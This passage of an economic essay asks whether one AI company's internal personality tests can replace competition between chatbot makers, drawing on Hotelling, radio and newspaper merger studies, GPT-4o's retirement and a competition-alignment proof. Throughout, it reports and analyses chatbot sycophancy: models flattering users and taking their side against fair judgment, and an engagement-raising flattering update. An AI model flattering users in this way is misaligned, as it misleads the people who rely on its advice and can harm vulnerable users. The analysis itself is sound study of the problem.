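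Different companies' models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects and answered the 100 requests from Jiang's study. Among models released at about the same time, the average distance between different developers' answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the objects, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 for Jiang's requests. Parikh found no overall trend after accounting for the models' size and price class. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had become more conventional, but Claude models reversed direction in their fifth generation.

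If rivals' models are already alike, replacing them with one company's tests would lose less variety. That supports the claim that tests can substitute for diversity between companies, but only because both offer little variety. Pressure on rivals to converge could be one reason their models are similar, but that wouldn't show whether their shared personality is a good one.

### Similar style, different conduct

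Measures of style can reveal something about values. A model that prefers to be "objective" will probably give a different kind of advice from one that prefers to be "poetic", and a change in those preferences shows what a developer has decided to encourage. Parikh also cites a dashboard where models from different companies rank options almost identically when forced to choose, so some of the similarity may extend to values.

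But a model's style can be a poor guide to its behaviour. "Sycophantic" was among the 15 least favoured traits for all nine models in Krishna and colleagues' study, yet Cheng and colleagues found that leading chatbots take users' side far more often than people do. The trait test also used only single answers, so it can't show whether a model keeps its view after a user has argued with it for an hour.

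Tests of conduct find larger differences. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. Another model judged whether the ten showed behaviours that experts consider good for people, such as supporting a user's own learning, or behaviours they consider harmful. The best and worst models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they showed the helpful behaviours, and by 38.6 points in how often they avoided the harmful ones. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that 18 models are converging in reasoning ability but differ more in interactive traits such as sycophancy.

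A spread of 38.6 points suggests that the choice of model matters more to users than comparisons of style imply. If companies differ more in conduct than in style, the true ratio of σ_c to σ_v is higher than 0.63, and one company's variants are a worse substitute for rivals. The spread alone doesn't show whether they do, because models from the same company may differ just as much. To find out, researchers would have to run the same conversations with the variants that a company tested and rejected.

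## When a single owner offers more variety than competitors

Rival companies' chatbots have a similar style. Economists have long explained such similarity by the fact that competitors who each want as many customers as possible often do best by imitating one another. An owner of several products, by contrast, gains little if they compete for the same people. If this holds for chatbots, one company with several personalities could give users more choice than several companies with one each. That would be the best economic argument that A/B tests inside one company can replace diversity between companies.

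### Two shops on one street

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined two shops on a street with customers spread evenly along it. In the simplest version, both charge the same price, so everyone walks to the nearer shop. If the shops stand a quarter of the way in from each end, each serves half the street. If one then moves to the middle, its share rises from 50% to 62.5%, because it keeps everyone on its own side and takes some of the other shop's customers. The other shop has the same incentive, so both end up side by side in the middle. Each still has half the customers, but the average walk has doubled from an eighth of the street to a quarter.

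Hotelling's own shops also set prices. If the street has length l, travel costs c per unit of distance, and shops A and B stand at distances a and b from their ends of the street, B's profit is

(c/2) × (l + (b − a)/3)².

The profit grows with b, so B gains by moving towards A. Fifty years later, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that this argument fails when the shops get close. Each shop can then win over the other's customers with a small price cut, so no pair of prices is stable. This objection is weaker when firms don't compete on price, as with free radio or the free version of a chatbot.

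Distance in this model can stand for any quality on which tastes differ. Hotelling's examples include the sweetness of cider and the platforms of American political parties, and he concluded that buyers everywhere face "an excessive sameness". For a chatbot, the street might run from cold to warm. A company that moves towards the middle has little risk of losing the users at its own end, because no rival is closer to what they want. Hotelling admitted that the incentive to move weakens if distant customers buy less, but he thought that products would still end up too much alike. He saw this as an argument for socialism, because shops run for the public would stand at the quarter points of the street. Hayek drew nearly the opposite lesson from competition, but he was asking how anyone finds out what customers want, while Hotelling assumed that shopkeepers already know.

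### One owner of three radio stations

Early economists of broadcasting worried about duplicated programmes and stations that all catered to the lowest common denominator, as Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005) recount in *The media and advertising*. Peter Steiner made the classic argument, in a 1952 article on radio, that under certain conditions a monopolist would offer listeners more variety than competing stations would.

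Suppose a town has 110 listeners, of whom 90 will listen only to type A programmes and 20 only to type B. Advertisers pay stations in proportion to their audience, and stations of the same type split that type's listeners evenly. Each station broadcasting type A compares its share of the 90 listeners with the 20 it would get by switching to B.

| Rival stations | Listeners each, if all broadcast A | Listeners for one that switches to B |
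|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 18 | 20 |

With three or four rival stations, all of them broadcast A, and the 20 people who want B have nothing to listen to. A station gains by switching to B only once there are five rivals. A single owner of three stations would broadcast A on one and B on another, reaching all 110 listeners, because a second station for A would only take listeners from the first.

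In general, rivals neglect a minority until the number of rivals exceeds the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority, so a small minority can go unserved even when there are many rivals. If the town also has 8 listeners who want only type C, competition won't supply it until there are 14 stations (11 for A, two for B and one for C), while a single owner needs only three stations to supply all three types.

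This seems to describe personality tests at rival AI companies well. If most users like a warm chatbot, each company's tests favour warmth, and the companies may all release the same personality. A single company offering several personalities would have no reason to build the warm one twice.

### Listeners who settle for second best

Beebe (1977) gave counterexamples to Steiner's result in *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*. The objection associated with Beebe concerns people who will accept a second choice.

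Suppose the 20 listeners still prefer B but will listen to A if B isn't available. A single owner can now reach all 110 people with one station on A. Adding B would only move 20 of them between its stations, so the owner has no reason to pay for it. A competing station that switches to B takes those 20 listeners from its rivals, which is worthwhile once there are enough stations. If five stations are on A, each has 22 listeners and would lose by switching. If six are on A, each has only about 18, so one switches to B and the minority gets the station it prefers.

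Most real cases lie in between. If s is the share of the 20 who will settle for A, the single owner gains 20(1 − s) listeners by adding B, which falls from 20 to zero as s rises from 0 to 1. Among rivals, one station switches to B once there are more than 4.5 + s stations, so the number needed rises only from five to six. Whether a single owner adds B therefore depends on how willing people are to settle for A, which hardly changes what rivals do.

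If there are only three or four stations and all listeners will accept a program they don't prefer, neither a single owner nor competing owners will serve a small minority. But a few competitors can serve a larger one. If 60 listeners prefer A and 40 prefer B, and all will accept either, one of three competing stations will broadcast B, because 40 listeners is more than a third of the whole audience. A single owner would still broadcast only A.

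### What happened when radio stations merged

In 1996, the US Congress unintentionally created a test of these ideas by relaxing the limits on how many radio stations one company could own in a city. The limit rose from three or four stations to between five in the smallest markets and eight in the largest, so ownership became more concentrated in some places than in others. *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2001) compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997, measuring variety by the number of programming formats, such as country, classical or top 40.

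| Stations in the market in 1993 | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| 15 to 29 | −3.6 | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| 30 or more | −9.0 | +1.2 | +4.2 |

Markets that lost the most owners gained the fewest stations but the most formats, as Steiner would have expected. Berry and Waldfogel used differences in the legal limits to separate the effect of ownership from other local changes. By their main estimate, each lost owner led to about 0.3 fewer stations and 0.15 more formats. The average market lost 3.7 owners, so concentration would explain about 0.6 of the 3.4 formats it gained.

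The rise in formats per station held up in every check, but the rise in total formats did not. When Berry and Waldfogel accounted for earlier trends in the 158 markets where they had data from 1989, the effect on total formats disappeared in two versions of the analysis and reversed in a third. The safest reading is that fewer owners produced about as much variety with fewer stations.

Two stations with the same owner in the same city had similar but not identical formats 28% of the time, compared with 18% for pairs of stations in general and 22% for stations that one company owned in different cities. Berry and Waldfogel suspect that crowding similar formats together keeps competitors out. In one of their examples, a monopolist has stations at the quarter points of Hotelling's street, and running a station costs as much as an audience of 0.17 brings in. A newcomer in the middle would attract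 0.188 and make a profit. If the monopolist moves its stations inwards, to 0.29 and 0.71, the newcomer would attract only 0.166 and so would stay away. The monopolist makes this move only to keep the newcomer out, and it leaves listeners at both ends farther from a station. Shared expertise or joint advertising sales could also explain some of the crowding, but the crowding was stronger in larger markets, where a smaller gap is enough to attract a newcomer.

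Formats are a coarse measure, since two rock stations can play quite different songs. Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, examined the playlists of 1,094 music stations between 1998 and 2001. For the main analysis, he compared the playlists of pairs of stations with the same format in the same city, before and after 46 changes in whether a pair had a common owner.

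After a merger, the two stations' playlists became less alike. The share of each station's playlist that went to artists the other didn't play rose by seven percentage points. But at least one of the two playlists usually became more like a competitor's, though the evidence for this is weaker. The merged pair gained listeners, its competitors lost about as many, and the total audience for the format stayed the same. The number of competing stations in the format also fell by 0.36, from an average of 2.6.

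These movements cancelled out, so the number of different artists on the air in a format didn't change significantly. But the number rose by 7% where one company came to own every station that Sweeting observed in a local format. This is the closest case in the radio evidence to Steiner's monopolist, and the gain is small. An owner that still had competitors used its second station partly to take their listeners.

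Sweeting also found that independent stations were less alike than Hotelling's model implies. He compared pairs of rivals that were the only two stations of their format in a city with pairs of stations in different cities, each the only one of its format there. The stations in different cities didn't compete for listeners, and they differed less from each other than the rivals did. Competition had pushed rivals apart somewhat, but common ownership pushed stations further apart. For the substitution claim, this means that rivals supply more variety, and a single owner adds less to it, than the simplest models imply.

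### Topics and viewpoints in newspapers

Newspapers are a better comparison for chatbots than music, because they express values as well as style. In *What's Fit To Print* (2001), George studied 207 American newspaper markets between 1993 and 1999, when many papers changed hands. She counted how many of about 150 subjects, from banking to gardening, had an assigned reporter or editor. When a market lost one owner, its papers covered about four more subjects (roughly 6%), even though the number of papers tended to fall. The remaining papers also began to differ more from one another in how they divided their staff.

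Newspaper sales per person didn't fall, and may have risen slightly, which George takes as a sign that readers weren't harmed. But someone whose favourite paper closes may buy the surviving one every day and like it less, so sales alone can't show whether readers were harmed. George concedes in a footnote that consumers' total benefit could fall even while readership grows. A chatbot company that judges a change in its menu by retention faces the same problem.

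Her count also covers subjects rather than opinions. Two papers that both employ a political reporter can still take opposing views, and an owner who adds a gardening page to one paper can still make both its papers support the same candidate. The European Journalism Observatory made this objection to the study, and added that diversity of opinion is most at risk where the owner's own interests are involved. Its example was the German publisher Springer, which intervened in a national debate about minimum wages.

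Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, measured viewpoints directly. They studied American daily papers in 1924, when most had a past or present tie to the Republican or Democratic party and hundreds of cities had competing papers. Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, but newspapers still avoided clustering on the more popular side. After allowing for a city's politics, one more Republican paper made a new paper about 15 percentage points less likely to be Republican.

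Gentzkow and colleagues then modeled the market and simulated what would happen if one company controlled all the newspapers in each city.

| | Separate owners | One owner per city |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with more than one paper | 256 | 126 |
| Cities with papers of both parties | 143 | 62 |
| Households reading papers of both parties | 2.9% | 1.1% |

Most of the loss came from having fewer newspapers. Where several papers survived, the share of cities with both parties represented fell only from 56% to 49%. A single owner wants its papers to differ so that they don't compete for the same readers. But Gentzkow and colleagues also assumed that anything making one party's label costly for the owner would affect all its papers, which pushes them toward the same party. The result depends partly on that assumption, and it comes from a simulation rather than observed mergers. The assumption suits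 AI companies quite well, because managers, lawyers or investors who dislike a set of values will probably dislike it in every personality the company offers.

The newspaper evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Steiner's argument. A single owner may well cover more subjects or offer more styles than competitors would, but it is less likely to offer more points of view.

### ChatGPT's menu of personalities

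In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with four optional ChatGPT personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. It has since changed the menu, and as of late 2026, users can choose styles such as "candid" or "quirky" and separately adjust the chatbot's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji. ChatGPT can therefore serve both people who like a cheerful assistant and people who find one tiresome, as a single owner would under Steiner's argument.

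These presets mainly change the tone. All of them operate under the same Model Spec, and when OpenAI launched the first four, it said that each met its standard in internal tests for sycophancy. That is reassuring for anyone who worries that a friendly preset will flatter people. But it also means that OpenAI applied one standard for how much agreement is too much, so users can't find out by comparing presets whether a different standard would serve them better.

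Tone and values overlap. A blunt answer may make a weakness in a business plan harder to ignore, and a sarcastic one may discourage someone from confiding in the chatbot. But a warmth setting may not change much that matters, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery swayed people about as much in a mechanical style as in a warm one. A user who turns warmth down may get the same approval in a less enthusiastic tone.

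A researcher could easily test whether the presets differ in more than tone by giving each one the 2,000 Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used, in which other people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counting how often it took the writer's side. OpenAI would be offering a real choice about values if "candid" did so half as often as the default, but only a style of speech if the two rates were about the same.

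The options on the menu may also resemble the sister stations that Berry and Waldfogel found, which differed from one another, but not by much. A start-up might hope to win users with a drier, less eager chatbot. If ChatGPT already has a setting that sounds dry, fewer people will try the newcomer, even if its advice would also be different. A crowded menu can discourage rivals even if OpenAI didn't design it to do so, and nothing suggests that it did.

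### Users who settle for the default

Whether Steiner's or Beebe's case fits chatbots depends on what people do when the default isn't their first choice. Many probably use it anyway, so tastes can differ a lot without many people being ready to leave. ChatGPT kept growing in 2025 while its default model was too agreeable. Users may also get used to a manner they disliked at first, as people with a cold chatbot seemed to in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though they had agreed to keep talking to it.

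This may not matter much for tone. A preset can consist of little more than a few extra instructions, so a company can add one even if it brings in hardly anyone new. Steiner's owner had to count listeners carefully because a radio station needs staff and a transmitter. A single company is likely to provide plenty of variety when adding it costs so little.

A personality with different values costs more. The company has to train and test it, and answer for what it says. It may also earn less. Let 20 of a company's 110 users prefer a chatbot that challenges them, and let s again be the share of those 20 who would otherwise use the default. Say that each user of the default is worth 1 to the company and each user of the challenging version is worth v, which may be below 1 if people have shorter conversations with it. Adding that version brings in 20(1 − s) new users worth v each, but it also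 lowers the value of 20s existing users from 1 to v. The company's gain, before any costs, is

20(1 − s)v − 20s(1 − v) = 20(v − s).

A company without rivals gains from offering the challenging version only if v, the value of each of that version's users, is greater than s, the share of them who would have settled for the default. If v is 0.8 and s is 0.9, the company loses 2 by offering it to 20 such people, even if building it costs nothing. An independent company that offered only the challenging version would earn 16 from the same 20 people. Such a company may still not appear, because if every company offers whichever version earns it more, they will all stay with the default until there are seven of them.

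An A/B test would also miss the benefit to users who prefer a new option but would have stayed with the default without it. Suppose that the two kinds of user are worth the same, and that 19 of the 20 would have stayed with the default. A test of the larger menu would find less than 1% more users, so the menu would look like a failure even though 18% of users now have a chatbot they prefer. To detect that benefit, the company would have to ask people whether they were better off.

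The users whose complaints brought GPT-4o back resembled Steiner's listeners, who switch off if they can't have what they want. A single owner has good reason to keep such people happy, so the variety it offers tends to depend on how attached people are to a model rather than how much they would benefit from it. Someone who loves a flattering model may threaten to leave over it, but people who mistake flattery for impartial advice, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did, won't ask for a more candid one. Neither a monopolist nor a rival that only counts users has a reason to build it for them.

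## What an independent rival adds

A rival can be useful even if its chatbot is no better. It gives users somewhere to go if a company withdraws or spoils the personality they rely on, and it gives everyone a second product to compare with the first. Its staff also decide for themselves what to measure, and they may look for a fault that the first company's tests don't cover. The substitution claim's premises about exit and judgement hold only if users can do without these benefits or one company can provide them itself.

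### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Altman restored it for paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, recalls that OpenAI said it would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it. In a livestream in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said the model was harming some users but promised paying adults would keep it, at least for now.

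The promise lasted about three months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could use it in their own custom chatbots until 3 April, but ordinary subscribers had 15 days' notice. Later that year, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

OpenAI said publicly that it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models now offered the warmth and creative help its fans had asked for. People briefed on the decision gave the *Wall Street Journal* another reason, in a story reprinted by To Vima. They said officials had told internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

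The 0.1% is about 100,000 people according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and could be hundreds of thousands according to the *Journal*. The percentage understates demand, because only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. But a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support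 group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o would appear in many such cases even if it were no worse than other models, because it was for a long time the default model of the most popular chatbot.

The litigation against OpenAI has since grown. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026. By December there were 33 coordinated private lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers say their suits pushed OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. If they are right, courts can discipline a company even when users have no alternative, though slowly and only after people have been hurt.

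### What one owner can take away

A single decision by OpenAI took GPT-4o's personality away from all its ChatGPT users, including people who seem to have done well with it. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o. An A/B test can find the personality that suits someone best, but the company can still stop offering it.

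In this case, though, the company withdrew a model linked to serious harm. Several independent owners would have made that harder, because a personality, good or harmful, disappears only when every company offering it drops it. Suppose four companies offer similar personalities and decide separately whether to drop them. If each has a 30% chance of dropping a good one, the chance that users lose it altogether is about 0.8% (0.3⁴), compared with 30% under a single owner. If each has a 70% chance of dropping a harmful one, the chance that all four drop it is about 24% (0.7⁴), compared with 70% under a single owner.

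A rival also can't offer the same model, only a similar one. Some of GPT-4o's fans tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programmers use its models, but they still depended on OpenAI.

It isn't clear how much the threat of losing subscribers influenced OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o in August. OpenAI says some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. They could have taken their money to a competitor, which presumably helped their case. By January, so few people used the model that losing them would have cost the company little. Being able to leave protects a group of users roughly in proportion to what they are worth to the company, and here it first protected people who wanted a model that flattered them.

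### Something to compare with

A company that tests two of its own variants learns only how they differ. If one flatters users in 40% of conversations and the other in 38%, the second looks like progress. A competitor's model that flatters users in 10% would show that the technology allows a much lower rate.

Anthropic has made such comparisons easier by releasing Petri, a version of its automated auditing tool that anyone can use. In Anthropic's audits, one Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, and another model grades the transcript. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models did better on Petri's sycophancy test than every other leading model it tried. A company's claim to have won its own test deserves some suspicion, but a competitor can rerun this one and dispute the result, which outsiders can't do with an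 A/B test on ChatGPT's users.

Anthropic's results were weaker on a different test, in which its models continued real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun, some of which had become sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic hadn't limited the test to conversations that needed correcting, so the target wasn't 100%. It thinks the differences reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. So a company can learn something important by comparing its own models, but not whether a competitor has found a way to make a model warm without being sycophantic.

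Human judgments are sometimes a better standard of comparison than a rival's model. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models' responses with human verdicts to measure how far the models took users' side. Comparing the models only with each other would have missed most of the problem, because they all shared it.

### A second opinion on what to measure

Anthropic began testing Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before releasing it to the public. In April 2025, OpenAI still had no such test in its launch process. The two had chosen to measure different things about the same kind of technology, which is the benefit one would hope for from independent companies.

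But the benefit didn't reach ChatGPT's users in time. Anthropic's test had existed for about three years when OpenAI released HH, the flattering update, and OpenAI adopted its own test only after the public complained. Hayek expected competitors to copy discoveries that bring success, but a sycophancy test brings no visible success, since customers rarely notice flattery that a company prevented. The main effect of Anthropic's test in 2025 may have been on OpenAI's critics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had no such test, and Anthropic's example made the omission harder to excuse.

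The companies still publish different figures on sycophancy. For conversations with real users, OpenAI reported only how much less often GPT-5 flattered people than GPT-4o did, not how often either did. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives absolute rates. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the 38,000 and about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09).

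Anthropic learned from that breakdown that Claude gave in more often when people pushed back, and that people pushed back most about relationships. It therefore wrote artificial conversations with this kind of pressure and trained its next models on them. In a stress test built from conversations where older models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement. The grader was also a Claude model, so it might share some of the faults it was meant to detect.

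OpenAI and Anthropic also state different aims. OpenAI set out its position in August 2025 and again in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic's is in *Claude is a space to think*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Says it doesn't optimise for it | Says it isn't necessarily aligned with being helpful |
| Return visits | Tracks them daily, weekly and monthly as a sign of usefulness | Has the same doubt as about time spent |
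| Advertising | Plans for clearly labelled ads, separate from answers, on the free and cheapest paid plans | None in Claude; promises to explain its reasons if this changes |

OpenAI and Anthropic both play down time spent as a measure of success, but they disagree about return visits. OpenAI accepts that less time in the product often means it worked, but considers return visits a good sign. Anthropic argues that the most useful conversation may be one that doesn't lead to another, and that advertising would give the company a reason to overlook this.

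These documents show what the companies want people to believe about them, which isn't always what their managers reward. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, and subscribers who stop coming back eventually stop paying. Its document doesn't rule out using retention to choose between models. But a single company would have to choose one approach to return visits for everyone. With two companies, users and researchers can at least see whether the different aims produce different chatbots.

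### When competition can make up for biased companies

All companies have some interests that differ from their users'. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues prove that if competing companies' interests are spread in the right way, users can still do almost as well as they would with a company that wanted exactly what they want.

Let a be what a user ends up doing and y the facts of the situation. The user's benefit is u(a, y), and provider i's benefit is Uᵢ(a, y). The main assumption is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every a and y

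|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

No single provider has to share the user's interests, but some weighted mix of the providers must come within ε of them.

In the version closest to a consumer market, each provider commits to a way of answering, as a company does when it releases a model. The user works out which provider would serve her best and uses only that one. Let U* be what she would get from a provider whose interests matched hers perfectly. In any equilibrium, meaning that no provider could gain by changing its answers alone, she gets at least

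U* − 2ε.

If she got less, any provider could win her by answering as the perfect provider would. In equilibrium none of them wants to, so each must do at least as well from the current outcome, and so must the weighted mix of their interests. But the mix differs from her own interests by at most ε in each of the two outcomes, so she can be at most 2ε worse off now than with the perfect provider. This contradicts the assumption that she gets less.

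Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models with ties to drug companies. In a made-up numerical version, a drug's maker is scored as +1 for company A and −1 for company B. The doctor cares only about the drug's quality, so the doctor's weights on quality and maker are (1, 0). A's model has weights (1, 1) and B's has (1, −1), so an equal mix of the two matches the doctor's weights. For one patient, A's drug has a quality of 4 and B's has a quality of 5.

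| Whose interests | Value if the doctor prescribes A's drug | Value if the doctor prescribes B's drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (1, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| A's model (1, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| B's model (1, −1) | 3 | 6 |
| Variant of A's model (1, 0.8) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Variant of A's model (1, 1.2) | 5.2 | 3.8 |

If A's model recommends A's drug, B gains by recommending the better drug, and the doctor switches to B's model. For another patient, the roles might be reversed. But if the doctor can only choose among A's variants at (1, 0.8), (1, 1) and (1, 1.2), all three recommend the worse drug, and every mix of them is biased towards A by at least 0.8. An A/B test could identify the least biased variant, but that variant would still give the wrong advice.

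The example also shows that a rival doesn't need the opposite bias to be useful. A model that leans towards A by t recommends B's drug only when it is better than A's by more than 2t. With A's variants, the doctor can lose up to 1.6 points of quality. A rival that also favoured A, but only by 0.2, would limit the loss to 0.4 points.

### Why a mix of variants isn't enough

One company could try to build variants that lean in opposite directions. Collina and colleagues tested variants of a single model on moral scenarios and films, and a weighted mix came much closer to the target than any one variant. This gives the substitution claim some support. But the weights mattered, since a simple average did worse on the films than the best single variant.

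The theorem also requires the providers to compete, as a courtroom example in the paper shows. A judge believes there is a 2/3 probability that a defendant is guilty, and she gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal. Their interests add up exactly to the judge's, so the right mix exists.

Now suppose that each lawyer knows the truth but acts as if the other weren't there. The prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" whenever that is true and also in half the cases where the defendant is guilty. An "innocent" report is then equally likely to be true or false, and the judge acquits when in doubt. She gets the verdict wrong in one case out of three and averages 5/3 points instead of 2. If the lawyers respond to each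 other, the prosecutor has a reason to expose the guilty defendants, and the judge can average the full 2 points.

Variants in an A/B test gain nothing by exposing each other's bad advice, and the same company profits whichever one the user gets. Adding even one independent rival can help. In simulations with up to six providers, Collina and colleagues found that adding a second provider significantly improved the user's worst equilibrium outcome in most cases.

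They call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that users understand how each model will behave and make the best use of it, and that all users want the same thing. It also assumes that providers care about what the user finally does, whichever model advised her. That fits a drug company, or an owner who wants to spread a political view, but it fits less well when companies mostly want to win the user's business.

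### Users who don't switch or compare

Real users don't switch chatbots for every small improvement, since they may have months of conversations stored with one or feel close to it. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that some GPT-4o users might grieve as they would for a friend. If a user switches only for a gain greater than s, the proof still works, but it guarantees only that her loss is no more than the larger of s and 2ε. She could therefore lose as much as s even with a perfect mix of rivals. A model that encourages attachment raises s, so competition may give the least protection to the users who are most attached to it.

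Perhaps few people compare chatbots. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but that includes support from friends, family and professionals. Still, a few careful users can protect the rest if everyone gets the same model, because the company must satisfy the careful ones to keep them. This protection weakens if the chatbot adapts to each person, since it can be candid with people who check its answers and flatter the rest.

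Rivals may also share a bias. Cheng and colleagues found excessive agreement in models from all the leading companies, and Anthropic found it in Claude after years of testing for it. A less biased rival still helps, as in the drug example, but only if users can tell that it is less biased. Otherwise a second opinion may make things worse. Two chatbots that each wrongly took the user's side in 25% of quarrels would both be wrong in only about 6% if their errors were independent. If they made the same errors, both would be wrong in 25%, and their agreement would give the user an extra reason to believe them.

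## How rivalry pushes companies towards the same measures

Rival AI companies may share faults because they judge their models by the same measures. They compete for the same people, and votes, ratings and return visits are the quickest way to see who is winning. Hotelling's shopkeepers copied each other's position on the street, but AI companies could end up with similar personalities by copying only each other's measures. More rivals would then add little diversity. Ratings and return visits are poor guides to what is good for users, however many companies use them.

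### When rivals make flattery more tempting

Whether competition encourages flattery depends on which way users move. Suppose a company makes its chatbot more flattering. Let g be the value of the extra use by people it already serves, and c the cost of complaints, lawsuits and people who give up on chatbots altogether. A company without rivals gains from flattery if

g > c.

A company with rivals also gains s from people who leave competitors because they like the new manner, and loses l when people tire of it and go elsewhere. It comes out ahead if

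g + s > c + l.

Suppose flattery brings a company a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, before counting users who switch companies. A company without rivals would lose 1 overall, so it doesn't make its chatbot flatter users. Now suppose the company has one rival, and flattery also attracts users worth 5 from that rival but eventually drives away users worth 1 to it. The company then gains 3 by flattering, and the rival loses 4. The rival can cut its loss to 1 by flattering too. The movements between them then cancel out, and both companies are worse off than if neither had started. But if the users flattery eventually drives away are also worth 5, neither company has a reason to start. Rivalry therefore makes flattery more tempting when flattery attracts more users from competitors than it eventually drives away to them.

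A company can also measure s sooner than l. People can take to a flattering chatbot within days but may need weeks to tire of it, as the falling ratings of warm models in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggest. A company that decides after a two-week test will see most of s but little of l.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had declared another code orange that spring, but to get more people working on sycophancy, according to the full *Wall Street Journal* article that Low reposted.

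Faster or more accurate answers could help a company meet a target for daily users without flattering them. But HH, the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, would also have helped to meet the target, because people who tried it were more likely to return each day.

Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December, two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called in a memo for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work. He wanted ChatGPT to be more personalised, faster and more reliable, and to handle a wider range of questions, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*. As an example of better use of user signals, he wrote in the memo that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

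Tangermann concludes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that OpenAI was relying more on user feedback to boost engagement, even if that meant more sycophancy. Nothing that the *Journal* quotes from the memo shows OpenAI accepting more sycophancy. The newspaper reports that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and could now enjoy the benefits. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that expert review and testing allow the company to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

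The code red was also less unusual than it sounded. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called it "a way of forcing company focus" in an interview (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*). Its research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before (Bloomberg, 2025, *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*). Still, under pressure from a competitor, OpenAI returned to the kind of signal that had misled it in April and chose a public leaderboard as its measure.

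### How LM Arena works

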